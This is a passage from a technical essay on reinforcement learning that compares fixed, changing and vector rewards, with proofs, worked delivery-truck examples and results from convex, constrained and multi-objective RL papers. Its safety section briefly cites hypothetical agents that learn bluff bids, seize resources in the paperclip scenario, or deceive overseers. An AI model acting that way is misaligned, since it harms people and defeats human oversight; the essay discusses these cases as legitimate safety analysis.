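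Mutti and colleagues note in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that scoring individual trajectories makes it possible to rank them but limits how a goal can rank policies.

### Why no reward on histories can require a coin toss

A defender might hope that a cleverer reward on a richer state would restore the expected criterion. The richest possible state is the whole history, so let R(h) be any number at all for each complete history h. If a policy produces h with probability p(h), its expected reward is Σ p(h)R(h), which is linear in p. The rest of the argument has three steps, which apply to runs of any finite length:

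1. Imagine that a policy that randomizes makes all its coin tosses before the run, one for every situation it might meet, and then looks up the results as it goes. Every history keeps the same probability. Each possible list of results is a deterministic plan, so the policy is a mixture of deterministic plans.
2. Because expected reward is linear in p, the policy's expected reward is the weighted average of what these plans earn.
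3. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one deterministic plan does as well as the random policy. If the random policy is optimal, every plan in the mixture is optimal too.

Lemma 1 relies on the same fact about fixed rewards on the original states, and adding memory to the state still doesn't make it possible for a 70/30 coin to be the only optimal policy. Ten rounds with two actions each allow 1,024 sequences of actions, and flipping the coin in every round can produce any of them. The coin is therefore optimal only if all 1,024 sequences earn the same reward, and then every other policy is optimal too.

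The proof assumes that the agent can consult its own history. If it can't, and must take the first action with the same probability p in all ten rounds while the final reward still depends on how often it took that action, its expected loss is (p − 0.7)² + p(1 − p)/10. This is lowest at p = 0.722. If the designer sets the target at 68% instead of 70%, the best value is exactly p = 0.7. A scalar signal can therefore single out a random policy if the agent can't see what the signal depends on. This doesn't support the specification claim, because the reward is a fixed function only of a state that the agent doesn't have, and the effect disappears once the designer supplies that state.

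If one machine should divide its time between two jobs, it loses nothing by being unable to choose at random, because counting works better. Randomness does matter if a hundred copies of the agent each act once without communicating. Under a shared deterministic policy they all do the same thing, and the loss is at least 0.09. If each copy chooses at random, the group's average loss is 0.0021. In this case the expected criterion is closer to what the designer wants, and no reward on a single agent's history can express it.

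### When the two criteria agree

In *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* (1970), Cyrus Derman noted that the two criteria define different problems. In *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Santos, Sardinha and Melo show when the criteria agree in endless runs. If f is linear, they always agree. For other continuous and bounded f, they agree for every stationary policy when the goal concerns long-run average shares and the environment is unichain. An environment is unichain if, under any deterministic stationary policy, the agent ends up in the same set of recurring states wherever it starts.

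The 70/30 example has only one state, so it is unichain. An agent that tosses a 70/30 coin in each round will have a share close to 70% in almost every long run. The result doesn't cover an agent that tosses the coin once and then repeats the same action, because that policy isn't stationary. That agent's realized loss stays at 0.21 however long the run is.

The L and R environment is not unichain, because an agent that never moves stays where it started. Suppose the goal is to spend 80% of the time in L, and the agent starts there with probability 0.8 and never moves. Its expected share of time in L is 80%. But in any single run the share is either 1 or 0, so the realized loss averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and longer runs don't reduce it.

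The criteria also differ under discounting, because the early steps always carry much of the weight. For the 70/30 coin, the realized loss of an endless run is 0.21(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or 0.07 when γ is 0.5 and 0.011 when γ is 0.9. Pooling the shares of K independent runs before applying f divides this loss by K. Santos and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex f, the gap is at least a constant divided by K, where the constant depends on how much the discounted shares vary between runs. They also added a small chance of jumping to any other state to three test environments. This made all three unichain and closed the gap for average shares, but not for discounted ones.

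In practice, the number of runs is finite and often small. Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimizing the expected criterion when the realized one matters. For n runs of T steps in an environment with S states, the bound is proportional to T√(S/n), up to a logarithmic factor, so quadrupling the number of runs halves it. They are most concerned about robots that learn in simulation and then get one attempt in the real world, so n is 1.

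### Single runs in experiments

Remembering where it has been can help an agent explore more evenly within a single run. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent placed between two rooms with just enough time to explore both. A policy without memory does best by choosing a room with equal probability each time the agent is in the middle. Its exploration is perfectly even when averaged over many runs, but in half of the runs it explores one room twice and never enters the other. An agent that remembers which room it has explored goes to the other one. The paper proves that a deterministic policy with memory is always enough when the goal is even exploration within a single run, and that a memoryless policy falls short from any point where the best memoryless policy has to randomize.

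Mutti and colleagues tested the difference on three tiny problems. In each, they compared the best policy for single runs, which they computed by treating whole histories as states, with the best policy for the expected criterion, over 1,000 runs:

- Exploration, with three states and runs of six steps. The history-based policy visited the states equally often in every run, so its entropy was always the maximum, log 3 or about 1.10. The other policy randomized in all three states and sometimes missed.
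- Imitation, with runs of twelve steps and an expert who spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The history-based policy matched this split exactly every time, and the other policy did not.
- Investment, with runs of five steps, a choice between safe and risky assets, and a score equal to the average of the worst 40% of outcomes. The history-based policy did significantly better because it could react to earlier gains and losses.

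These environments were deliberately as simple as possible, so they show that the gap exists but not how large it is in realistic problems.

### The cost of a complete record

For the 70/30 goal, a run of T rounds needs (T + 1)(T + 2)/2 states, which is 5,151 for 100 rounds. That is manageable, but a goal that depends on how often each state-action pair occurs needs a count for every pair. With ten states and four actions there are 40 counts, and after 100 steps there are up to about 5 × 10³⁴ possible combinations of their values.

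Discounting makes the record larger because the order of actions then matters. In ten rounds of the 70/30 example with γ = 1/2, each of the 1,024 sequences has a different discounted share, so the record needs 2,047 states instead of 66. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that under discounting every history has its own running total, so there are as many totals as histories, although a total is easier to update than a full history.

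They also prove that finding the best single-run policy is NP-hard even when f is smooth and convex. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. The agent passes through one state per number and decides whether to include it, and f is the squared distance between the sum of the included numbers and the target. If the numbers are 3 and 5 and the target is 4, no single run can reach the target. Under the expected criterion, the agent can reach it by including each number half the time, since the average sum is then 4. Allowing this kind of randomizing makes the expected problem convex and easy to solve, and the repair removes that advantage.

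The difficulty is mainly computation rather than the amount of experience the agent needs. Mutti and colleagues show that total regret over N runs in an unknown environment grows only as √N if a planning routine supplies the best policy for any known environment and f is linear in known features.

At each step, Santos and colleagues' agent uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate possible futures from its current state and record, then chooses one action, so it doesn't have to solve the whole problem in advance. They compared the agent with a random policy and with the best policy for the expected criterion, over ten runs in each setting. In the results below, lower scores are better.

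| Goal and environment | Random policy | Best for the expected criterion | Tree search with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Exploration, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Exploration, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

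The record helped in every case but one. However, the method needs a simulator of the environment and 4,000 simulated futures for every action. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the table of running totals may be impractical for large environments.

### Shorter records for exploration and limits

Some goals need much less than a full history. Exploration bonuses, for example, change during training only because the agent's visits accumulate. Creus Castanyer and colleagues add whatever the bonus depends on, such as the visit counts or a learned summary of them, to the agent's state. The bonus is then a fixed function of this larger state, provided the record can be updated from the agent's latest step alone. They report better exploration with several kinds of bonus, including in 3D navigation and with images as input. They hypothesize that generalizing over a larger set of states is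 easier for neural networks than learning from a changing reward.

One of their bonuses also works for an agent that plans ahead. It gives a reward of 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state, so the total depends only on the final counts, not the order of visits. Ten visits split evenly between two states give a total of 6.46, while ten visits to one state give 5.02. A planner would therefore still spread its visits evenly, unlike a planner whose reward is 1.4 − 2x̄.

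For goals with limits, the multiplier can serve as the record of the past. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two of them and as much as possible in the third. No fixed weights produce this behavior, for the same reason that no fixed multiplier solves the L and R environment. So the agent learns a policy that takes the current multipliers as an extra input. When the policy runs, each multiplier rises while its place gets too little time, so it keeps a running record of the shortfall.

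They prove that the agent meets every limit in the long run with probability one, and that its main reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size of the multipliers and B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed a limit. In their largest test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four limits in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But no single setting of the multipliers gives the right behavior, so the update must keep running while the agent is in use. The agent also learns its response to each multiplier as if that multiplier would never change.

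An agent that planned for these changes in the multiplier would gain little. For one limit, let g be the amount by which a step exceeds the limit, so the multiplier changes from λ to λ − ηg. The reward λg equals the fall in λ²/(2η), plus ηg²/2. Over a run that starts with λ = 0, the falls add up to at most zero, so the multiplier can't contribute more than ηB²/2 per step on average, where B is a bound on the size of g. This bound depends on multiplying λ by g. If the reward were λ times the whole amount, the agent could get more reward by letting λ grow first.

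*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) builds its reward on such differences. It adds the total violation so far, z, to the state and gives the agent r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where z′ is the violation after the step. The function Φ is zero when z is negative, curves upward until z reaches a threshold W, and then rises in a straight line with slope Λ. Since the differences cancel along the run, the total is the ordinary reward minus Φ at the final violation. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues also records the violation but gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent breaks the limit, which enforces the limit in every run. Under Yu and colleagues' reward, the agent may still gain from a small violation because the slope of Φ is bounded.

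Suppose that the second action earns 1 and the first earns nothing, but the agent must take the first at least 70% of the time. Each second action adds 0.7 to z and each first action subtracts 0.3. Over T steps, the final z is the number of second actions minus 0.3T, so replacing a first action with a second earns 1 and raises the penalty by the slope of Φ. If Λ is greater than 1, the best plan ends at z = W/Λ, where that slope is 1, and can take the actions in any order. The agent then takes the second action W/Λ more times than allowed, which is a negligible share of a long run if W grows more slowly than T.

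Keeping the reward fixed also speeds up learning. When a multiplier changes, so do the values the agent has estimated for every state, which makes good rates hard to prove. For the broad class of environments that Yu and colleagues study, earlier computationally efficient methods guaranteed that lost reward and total violation each grow no faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. Yu and colleagues improve this to √T for both, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The agent doesn't need extra experience to learn how z behaves, because the designer already knows the rule for updating it.

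Adding z to the state takes extra computation. To keep the number of states finite, Yu and colleagues round z to a grid with a spacing of 1/√T. For T = 10,000 steps, the grid has about four million points for every original state. The amount of arithmetic grows as T^(5/2), so ten times as many steps require more than 300 times as much arithmetic.

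## Do changing rewards answer the critics who want vector rewards?

Every method so far that reached a goal that a fixed reward could not tracked more than one number, such as shares of time, counts of actions or totals under several rewards. Some researchers think the reward itself should contain those numbers. Vamplew and colleagues argue for this most fully in their reply to Silver and colleagues. A changing reward meets some of their objections, but not all.

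### The case for vector rewards

An agent that does more than play a board game usually has several aims that conflict. A self-driving car, for example, should save time and energy while avoiding harm to its passengers, other people, animals and property. With a vector reward, a utility function specifies how to trade off the numbers for these aims. With a scalar reward, someone has to combine them before the agent sees them. Vamplew and colleagues object to this on theoretical grounds:

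- Weighted sums miss some trade-offs. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where one objective can improve only if another gets worse. Where the front curves inward, no choice of weights favors the outcomes in the hollow.
- Some priorities have no scalar form. Lexicographic priorities, where one objective always comes before another, are an example.
- An agent that sees only one number can't prepare for a change in preferences, because it never learns how its actions affect each objective.

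The critics accept that scalar reward is enough for some of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, such as imitation and acquiring knowledge. They disagree about social intelligence and the full human use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing that person's trust. These examples are weaker than the theoretical objections, because an agent that maximizes a single reward over a long period already has a reason to protect people's trust if it will need their cooperation again.

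Their evidence from biology can also be read in more than one way. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but it has produced animals with separate drives, including hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues grant that a region of the human brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, might represent a "common currency" of value. But the weight given to each drive depends on the context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal, and they take this as evidence against a single objective. A defender of scalar reward could reply that a scalar with shifting weights is a changing reward, or even a fixed one if hunger is part of the state.

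Vamplew and colleagues also consider whether an agent could start with a scalar reward and derive a vector from it internally. Evolution did something similar when it gave animals taste receptors for particular nutrients, which signal immediately a benefit that comes much later. In software agents, splitting a main reward into several related signals sometimes speeds up learning. But Vamplew and colleagues argue that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure to do this, so it is more practical for designers to build in the vector. They also expect designers to find several rewards easier to specify than one reward that covers everything. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it doesn't show that scalar reward is insufficient in principle.

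### Which multi-objective goals can a fixed reward express?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, turn the objection about weights into a theorem. They consider an agent with k reward functions, whose returns are J₁ to Jₖ. A multi-objective goal is any rule that ranks all policies using only these returns. Skalse and Abate prove that a fixed scalar reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking follows a weighted sum w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ. The proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* has roughly four steps:

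1. Every return is linear in the occupancy measure. This applies to J₁ to Jₖ and to the return J of any single reward that might replace them.
2. Two policies with the same J₁ to Jₖ tie under the goal. If the single reward reproduces the ranking, the two policies must also have the same J.
3. The achievable occupancy measures fill a solid region, so there is room to move a little in every relevant direction. Any move that leaves J₁ to Jₖ unchanged must therefore leave J unchanged too.
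4. A linear function that can change only when J₁ to Jₖ change is a weighted sum of them, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

The theorem resembles one from 1955 by the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that if a group's preferences depend only on its members' expected utilities, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Skalse and Abate needed a new proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered every gamble over them. In reinforcement learning there can be infinitely many trajectories, and policies can produce only some of the probability distributions over them.

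Like Subramani and colleagues, they ask for the whole ranking of policies, not just the best one. If only the best policy mattered, and it were deterministic, a designer could subtract a point for every action that departs from it, but would already have to know the best policy to do so.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with the goal of maximizing the smallest return. They suggest that the best policy may need memory, because the right action can depend on how much of each reward the agent has received. This reasoning fits the realized criterion better than their theorem, which concerns expected returns. If one action gives a point of the first reward and another gives a point of the second, a policy without memory that chooses each half the time is optimal for expected returns. The theorem still holds, because no fixed reward makes that even split the only best policy.

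The same paper also bears on Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent attitudes to risk. Suppose a designer prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the return. Skalse and Abate show that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, two fixed rewards can rank all trajectories the same way only if one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A logarithm preserves the ranking but does not have this form, so no fixed reward has a return equal to the logarithm of another's, unless the original reward is trivial.

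### Two villages and three delivery plans

A small example shows how a changing reward deals with the objection about weights. A truck takes crates of supplies to two villages, and each day is a separate episode. It can deliver all its crates to the northern village, all to the southern one, or some to each, which adds driving time between the villages.

| Plan | Crates for the north | Crates for the south | Return with weights w and 1 − w |
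|---|---|---|---|
| All north | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| All south | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No plan is better than Split for both villages. But for any w, either All north or All south earns at least 5, so no choice of w makes Split the best plan.

Suppose the goal is to make the smaller of the two villages' averages as large as possible. A cost player can reward the agent only for crates to the village that has received less so far, or to the north if they are tied. The agent delivers everything to the north on day 1 and everything to the south on day 2, then repeats. After any even number of days, each village has received an average of 5 crates a day, compared with 4 under Split. After an odd number of days K, the smaller average is 5 − 5/K, which is above 4 from day 7 on.

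The changing reward never selects Split either, because the agent responds to some set of weights each day and no weights favor Split. The method succeeds because combining the other two plans gives both villages more than Split does. The same holds for expected returns in general, because they are linear in the occupancy measure and any mixture of achievable occupancy measures is also achievable. The front therefore has no hollows once the agent can randomize. The hollows that Vamplew and colleagues describe appear when the agent has to use deterministic policies without memory, or when each episode counts separately. Even without hollows, fixed weights still run into the scalarization fallacy. With weights of one half each, All north, All south and every mixture of them tie.

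A coin toss each morning would give each village an expected 5 crates a day without changing the reward, but the crates would take longer to even out. After ten days, the worse-off village has an expected average of only 3.8 crates a day, and that figure takes 16 days to pass 4. With alternation, it passes 4 in two days because the cost player corrects every imbalance.

If the supplies spoil overnight, the alternating schedule leaves one village with nothing each day, and an average of 5 crates doesn't help whichever village that is. Split gives the worse-off village 4 crates each day. But no sequence of weights the cost player chooses will lead the agent to Split, because some other plan scores higher under any weights.

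A different scalar reward does work. The designer can set each evening's reward to the smaller of the two deliveries, so All north and All south earn 0 and Split earns 4. With one decision a day, this reward is fixed. If the truck made many stops, the agent would need to know what each village had received so far in order to plan. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, by Peng, Tian and Fain, handles goals of this type, where the utility function applies to each trajectory. Its Bellman equation accounts for time and the reward accumulated so far. This is a form of state augmentation, and the augmented state has to include a total for each objective.

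### Priorities and thresholds

Suppose the northern village has absolute priority, and the southern village matters only when two plans are equally good for the north. Giving the south a weight of 1/100 produces the wrong answer wherever sending one crate fewer to the north lets more than 100 extra reach the south. In a particular environment with finitely many states and actions, some small weight selects the best policy. But the designer has to know the environment to choose that weight, and the ranking of other policies will still be wrong.

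A changing reward can't start from this goal directly, because the game between the two players needs a function f, and no real-valued function produces a lexicographic ranking. Policies with the same return x for the north still differ in what they give the south, so their scores must spread over an interval. The intervals for different values of x can't overlap, because more for the north always scores higher. Each interval therefore contains a ratio of two whole numbers that no other interval contains. There are only countably many such ratios, but the possible values of x form a continuum, so there can't be a different ratio for every x.

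The designer can still reach the best policy in two stages. The first stage is an ordinary problem, finding the most that the north can get. The second maximizes deliveries to the south while keeping the north at that level, which is a constrained problem that a changing multiplier can solve. This answers the objection for someone who only wants the best policy.

Thresholds are harder to handle with changing rewards. Suppose each of the two villages needs an average of at least 6 crates a day, and the goal is to meet the needs of as many villages as possible. Always delivering to the same village meets one village's needs, but alternating gives each village 5 crates and meets neither's. Combining two good policies is therefore worse than following either one, so the goal is not convex. A cost player that favors the neglected village leads to the worst result.

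Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four goals of these kinds. The table's last column follows from the mathematics of convex goals, not from their paper.

| Goal | When a fixed reward gives the right ranking | Can a changing reward reach the best expected returns? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order of priority | Only if no lower priority adds anything new | Yes, in stages |
| Highest possible smallest return | Only if the same objective is lowest under every policy | Yes |
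| Most thresholds met | Only if every policy meets the same thresholds | Not in general |
| Best second return once the first reaches a limit | Only if every policy or none meets the limit, or the two rewards rank policies identically | Yes |

### When preferences change

Suppose an agent is rewarded only for deliveries to the north and learns that All north is worth 10, All south 0 and Split 4. If the designer now cares only about the south, the agent must try the plans again, because the values it stored contain no information about deliveries there. An agent that had stored the vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) could look up the new values without retrying the plans. Vamplew and colleagues call the more flexible approach multi-policy learning, in which an agent follows the best behavior for its current preferences while also learning about other possible ones.

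A changing reward doesn't answer this objection. It makes the problem more frequent, since the cost player may change the weights in every round and the agent must adapt to each change. It is easy to give the cost player a new utility function, but the agent still has to learn how to act on it. Giving the agent the current weights as an extra input, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do with their multipliers, lets it prepare for a range of preferences. This is an improvement, but the agent then receives more than a scalar signal.

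Vector rewards help only with preferences about objectives that someone recorded. If the designer later wants to save fuel and nobody measured fuel use, an agent with vector rewards has to start learning, just as an agent with a scalar reward would.

Storing vectors doesn't guarantee good decisions either. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (2025), whose corresponding author is Vamplew, examines agents that keep a vector of values for each action and apply a utility function to it. According to the paper, such agents can have problems when outcomes depend on chance and the goal concerns expected returns.

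The delivery example shows why. Suppose the northern road is open on half of all days, at random. When it is closed, the truck can only deliver everything to the south. When it is open, the agent chooses between All north and Split. If it applies the utility function to its options on an open day, the smallest delivery is 0 for All north and 4 for Split, so it chooses Split. Its expected deliveries over all days are then (2, 7). Choosing All north would have given (5, 5), because the south already receives everything on closed days. The agent has the whole vector but ignores what happens on other days. A cost player that rewards deliveries to the neglected village would respond to the shortfall in the north by moving the agent to All north.

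### The vector moves to the cost player

In the first version of the example, the agent earns a reward of 10 every day, for crates to the north on day 1, for crates to the south on day 2, and so on. These rewards don't show how the villages compare.

Suppose the cost player saw only these rewards. On day 1 it rewards deliveries to the north, so the agent's reward would be 10 whether the south had received 0 crates or 10. But the cost player needs the south's total to set the weights for day 2, so it has to observe each village's deliveries separately. The agent's reward is a scalar, but the method still needs the vector of deliveries.

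The same is true of every convex goal. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that with finitely many states and actions, goals that depend on the occupancy measure are equivalent to goals that depend on a vector of returns. The conversion gives each state-action pair its own reward, which is 1 when the agent uses that pair and 0 otherwise. The vector of returns is then the occupancy measure, up to a constant factor. The 70/30 example therefore has two objectives, the shares of the first and second actions. The convergence theorem that Zahavy and colleagues prove for convex goals is also a theorem about vector rewards.

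Ganesh and Aggarwal study goals of the form f(J₁, …, J_M), where f is now a concave utility to maximize. The weight on each objective is the slope of f with respect to that objective's return, at the current returns. One family of utilities, used in network design to share capacity fairly, gives an objective with return J a weight of 1/J^α. With α = 0, all objectives get equal weight. With α = 2, an objective whose return is 2 gets 16 times the weight of one whose return is 8. The agent still follows a weighted sum at each update, but the algorithm has to estimate all M returns to find the weights.

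Estimating the weights causes a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have. Take α = 1, where the weight is 1/J, and suppose the true return J is 5 but the estimate is 4 half the time and 6 the other half. The estimate is right on average, but the weight averages (1/4 + 1/6)/2, or about 0.208, instead of 0.2. Ganesh and Aggarwal call this the bias barrier. Larger batches of trajectories reduce the bias. But if the slopes of f satisfy only a basic smoothness condition, earlier policy-gradient methods need about 1/ε² trajectories per update, and about 1/ε⁴ in total, to get within ε of the optimum.

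They vary the batch size at random. Half the time the algorithm uses 2 trajectories, a quarter of the time 4, an eighth of the time 8, and so on up to a maximum. It starts with the weights estimated from one trajectory, then adds the difference between the weights from the whole batch and those from its first half, scaled up to compensate for the rarity of that batch size. On average these corrections add up to the weights that the largest batch would have given, while the average number of trajectories grows only with the logarithm of the largest batch. This brings the total down to about 1/ε² samples, the best rate for a single reward. If f is smoother still, the main part of the bias cancels, and the ordinary method reaches the same rate. So a method that has to observe the vector need not have a worse dependence on ε.

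### Scalar learners under a vector controller

A defender of scalar reward can accept all this and reply that the agent still needs only a scalar. The algorithm that learns to drive the truck receives one number at a time, and nobody has to redesign it for two villages. Research on multi-objective problems had provided good evidence for this reply long before *Reward is Enough* was published.

Mannor and Shimkin's *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (2001) gives a method for a designer who wants the long-run average of a reward vector to end up in a target set. The method builds on a 1956 theorem by the mathematician David Blackwell. Whenever the environment returns to a certain reference state, a controller compares the average vector so far with the target set. If the average lies outside the set, the controller finds the direction u from the average to the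 nearest point of the set, then hands control to a standard learning algorithm that maximizes the scalar reward u·m, where m is the reward vector at each step. In the village example, with a target of at least 4.5 crates each, the direction after day 1 points straight toward more deliveries to the south.

There are infinitely many possible directions, but Mannor and Shimkin prove that a finite number of learners is enough if the designer accepts a slightly larger target set. They tested the method with nine directions on a simulated greenhouse where the permitted humidity depended on the temperature. In the run they show, two directions would have been enough.

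Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, develop this into two algorithms. One keeps a learner for each direction, and the other holds one direction constant long enough for the agent to learn before moving to the next. They also extend the approach to constrained problems. They emphasize that the resulting policy is not stationary, because it depends on the running average, which isn't part of the usual state.

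This can be an advantage. Suppose a cooler brings a room to between 10 and 14 degrees and a heater brings it to between 24 and 28, depending on the weather, and the target is an average between 19 and 21. If an agent runs the heater for any fixed share of the time, the weather can move the average over a range of four degrees, so the agent can't guarantee the target. Steering guarantees it by cooling whenever the average is above 21 and heating whenever it is below 19. Mannor and Shimkin show that stationary policies cannot reach some targets when the environment can vary arbitrarily. When it can't, a stationary policy that randomizes is enough.

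The critics have themselves worked on steering. In *Reinforcement learning of pareto-optimal multiobjective policies using steering* (2015), Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues switch between deterministic policies and note that switching may beat some stationary deterministic policies on every objective, as alternating beats Split. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (2017), Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues report substantial gains over stationary deterministic policies.

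Researchers still use the idea. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) recomputes the weights from the direction between the current average and the target set. It contrasts this with choosing weights by trial and error, which can't guarantee that no better weights exist. It also addresses the problem that an agent in a continuous environment may never return to exactly the same state, so a method that waits for one reference state could wait forever.

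Skalse and Abate prove that fixed rewards can't express most multi-objective goals. When such a goal is a differentiable utility U of the returns J₁, …, Jₖ, they suggest following the gradient of U. By the chain rule, this gradient is the sum of the gradients of the separate returns, each multiplied by the partial derivative of U with respect to that return. So at each step the agent improves an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that change as its returns change.

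All this counts against Vamplew and colleagues' claim that intelligence developed for several rewards also works for a single reward, "whereas the inverse is not true". Mannor and Shimkin's controller turns algorithms built for a single reward into a method for several, with a proof that it works. Silver and colleagues were at least partly right to expect that progress on the scalar problem would carry over to problems with several rewards.

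Whether the agent needs only a scalar then depends on what counts as part of the agent. Silver and colleagues describe reward as "a special scalar observation", which suggests that whatever computes it is part of the agent's environment. On that definition, the learner in the truck is the agent, and the defenders are right. But the learner needs the controller to balance the two villages as the designer wanted, and the two together do receive a vector. If the controller sat in the truck's own computer, most people would probably call it part of the agent. Some versions of steering make the learner and the controller even harder to separate. Mannor and Shimkin point out that certain learning algorithms can improve all the policies at once, whichever one is in use. To do that, the system needs the whole vector at each step so that it can calculate the reward for every direction.

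### The safety argument

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that scalar reward would be undesirable even if it were sufficient. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help it and eventually build a corporation, which Silver and colleagues present as a path to general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. In their more ordinary example, software that trades a household's solar power might learn to submit bluff bids, because its reward depends only on the household's comfort and costs.

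The critics propose a cycle of review and adjustment. An agent first learns the best policies for many possible utility functions, then uses the one that fits the current preferences, and an overseer reviews the results. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer can select another policy without retraining. If an objective was missing, the designers have to add it. Separate objectives also allow better explanations. An agent with a scalar reward can report only that an action maximized its reward, while one with a vector reward can report which objective it gave up and what a different trade-off would have produced. The agent with a vector reward can also detect when it doesn't know the right trade-off. For example, if a parrot got loose in an automated factory whose control system had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, the system could refer the decision to a person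 or shut down safely.

Vamplew and colleagues don't test these design arguments in experiments. A vector also doesn't protect against an objective that nobody included. The paperclip agent would be just as dangerous with separate rewards for the number, strength and shine of its paperclips. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that overseers might fail to control a superhuman agent, which could deceive them or reason in ways they can't follow. The case for transparency is stronger, because transparency requires only that someone keep the objectives separate.

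A changing reward provides part of that transparency, since the cost player already records each objective and the weights it sets, and an overseer could inspect both. But the record doesn't include what the agent has learned about the alternatives, so an overseer couldn't use it to see what another trade-off would have led to.

The way a changing reward balances objectives is a more serious problem when one of them is safety. Suppose the two numbers in the delivery example measure output and safety instead of crates for two villages. All north is then fast and dangerous, All south is safe but produces nothing, and Split is moderate on both measures. The cost player reaches an average of 5 on both by making every other day dangerous. A limit on each day's safety would exclude that schedule, but no changing weights would then lead the agent to choose Split. To get Split, the designer would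 have to score each day's output and safety together.

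## What difference does it make in training and deployment?

When training ends, a team has to decide what to keep. If the changing reward defines the task, its latest version should be worth saving, because someone could use it to train a replacement agent or check the old one. If it only helps to solve the task, the team should save the goal function and can discard the reward. The team also has to decide which policies to keep, because the theorem proves that the average of all the policies approaches the goal, but not that the last one does.

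In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári simulated a one-state problem in which the agent takes the first action with probability x and should make x as small as possible while keeping it at 1/2 or more. The right answer is therefore 1/2. With a multiplier λ on the limit, the agent minimizes x + λ(1/2 − x). When λ is below 1, the best x is 0, and when λ is above 1, the best x is 1. At λ = 1, the correct multiplier, every x gives the same value. If a team saved the reward with λ = 1 and used it to train a new agent, that agent would have no reason to prefer any policy.

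### Which side should adjust slowly?

The usual method adjusts the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly, but Szepesvári argues for the reverse. The table, calculated from his example, gives x over ten rounds for three arrangements.

| Round | Fast policy, slow multiplier | Slow policy, fast multiplier | Fast policy with an entropy bonus, slow multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.401 |
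| 2 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.468 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.492 |

In the first arrangement, the multiplier starts at 0.96 and changes after each round by 0.1 times the shortfall, 1/2 − x. The agent always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, so x alternates between 0 and 1. The average is 1/2, as required, but half of the policies never take the first action and the other half take it twice as often as necessary. Smaller steps don't help, because x is still 0 or 1 whenever the multiplier isn't exactly 1.

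In the second arrangement, the policy moves by only 0.1 per round, and the multiplier, which can range from 0 to 2, adjusts fully before each move. When x is below 1/2, the multiplier rises to 2 and the agent's cost becomes 1 − x, so the agent raises x. When x is above 1/2, the multiplier drops to 0 and the cost becomes x, so the agent lowers x. In effect, the agent minimizes the larger of x and 1 − x, whose only minimum is at x = 1/2. x overshoots 1/2 by less than one step, and it settles there if the steps shrink over time.

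The larger of x and 1 − x is a worst case over two fixed rewards, like the one that ranked policies correctly in the 70/30 example. Szepesvári relies on Danskin's theorem, by which, under certain conditions, the slope of the worst-case cost at x equals the slope of the ordinary cost under whichever multiplier is worst for x. An agent that sees one reward at a time can therefore follow a specification that no single reward expresses, provided the multiplier keeps adjusting to the worst one for the agent's current policy.

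The agent must also change gradually. If it solved each round's problem completely, it would keep jumping between 0 and 1 however fast the multiplier moved. To get a good final policy this way, Szepesvári therefore needs an algorithm that takes small gradient steps. He suspects that other researchers made the policy change quickly because the analysis is simpler and they could reuse existing algorithms unchanged.

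He wrote that a slow multiplier "just cannot work", but he had not seen a complete analysis of his own alternative and listed its proof as an open problem.

### Methods whose last policy converges

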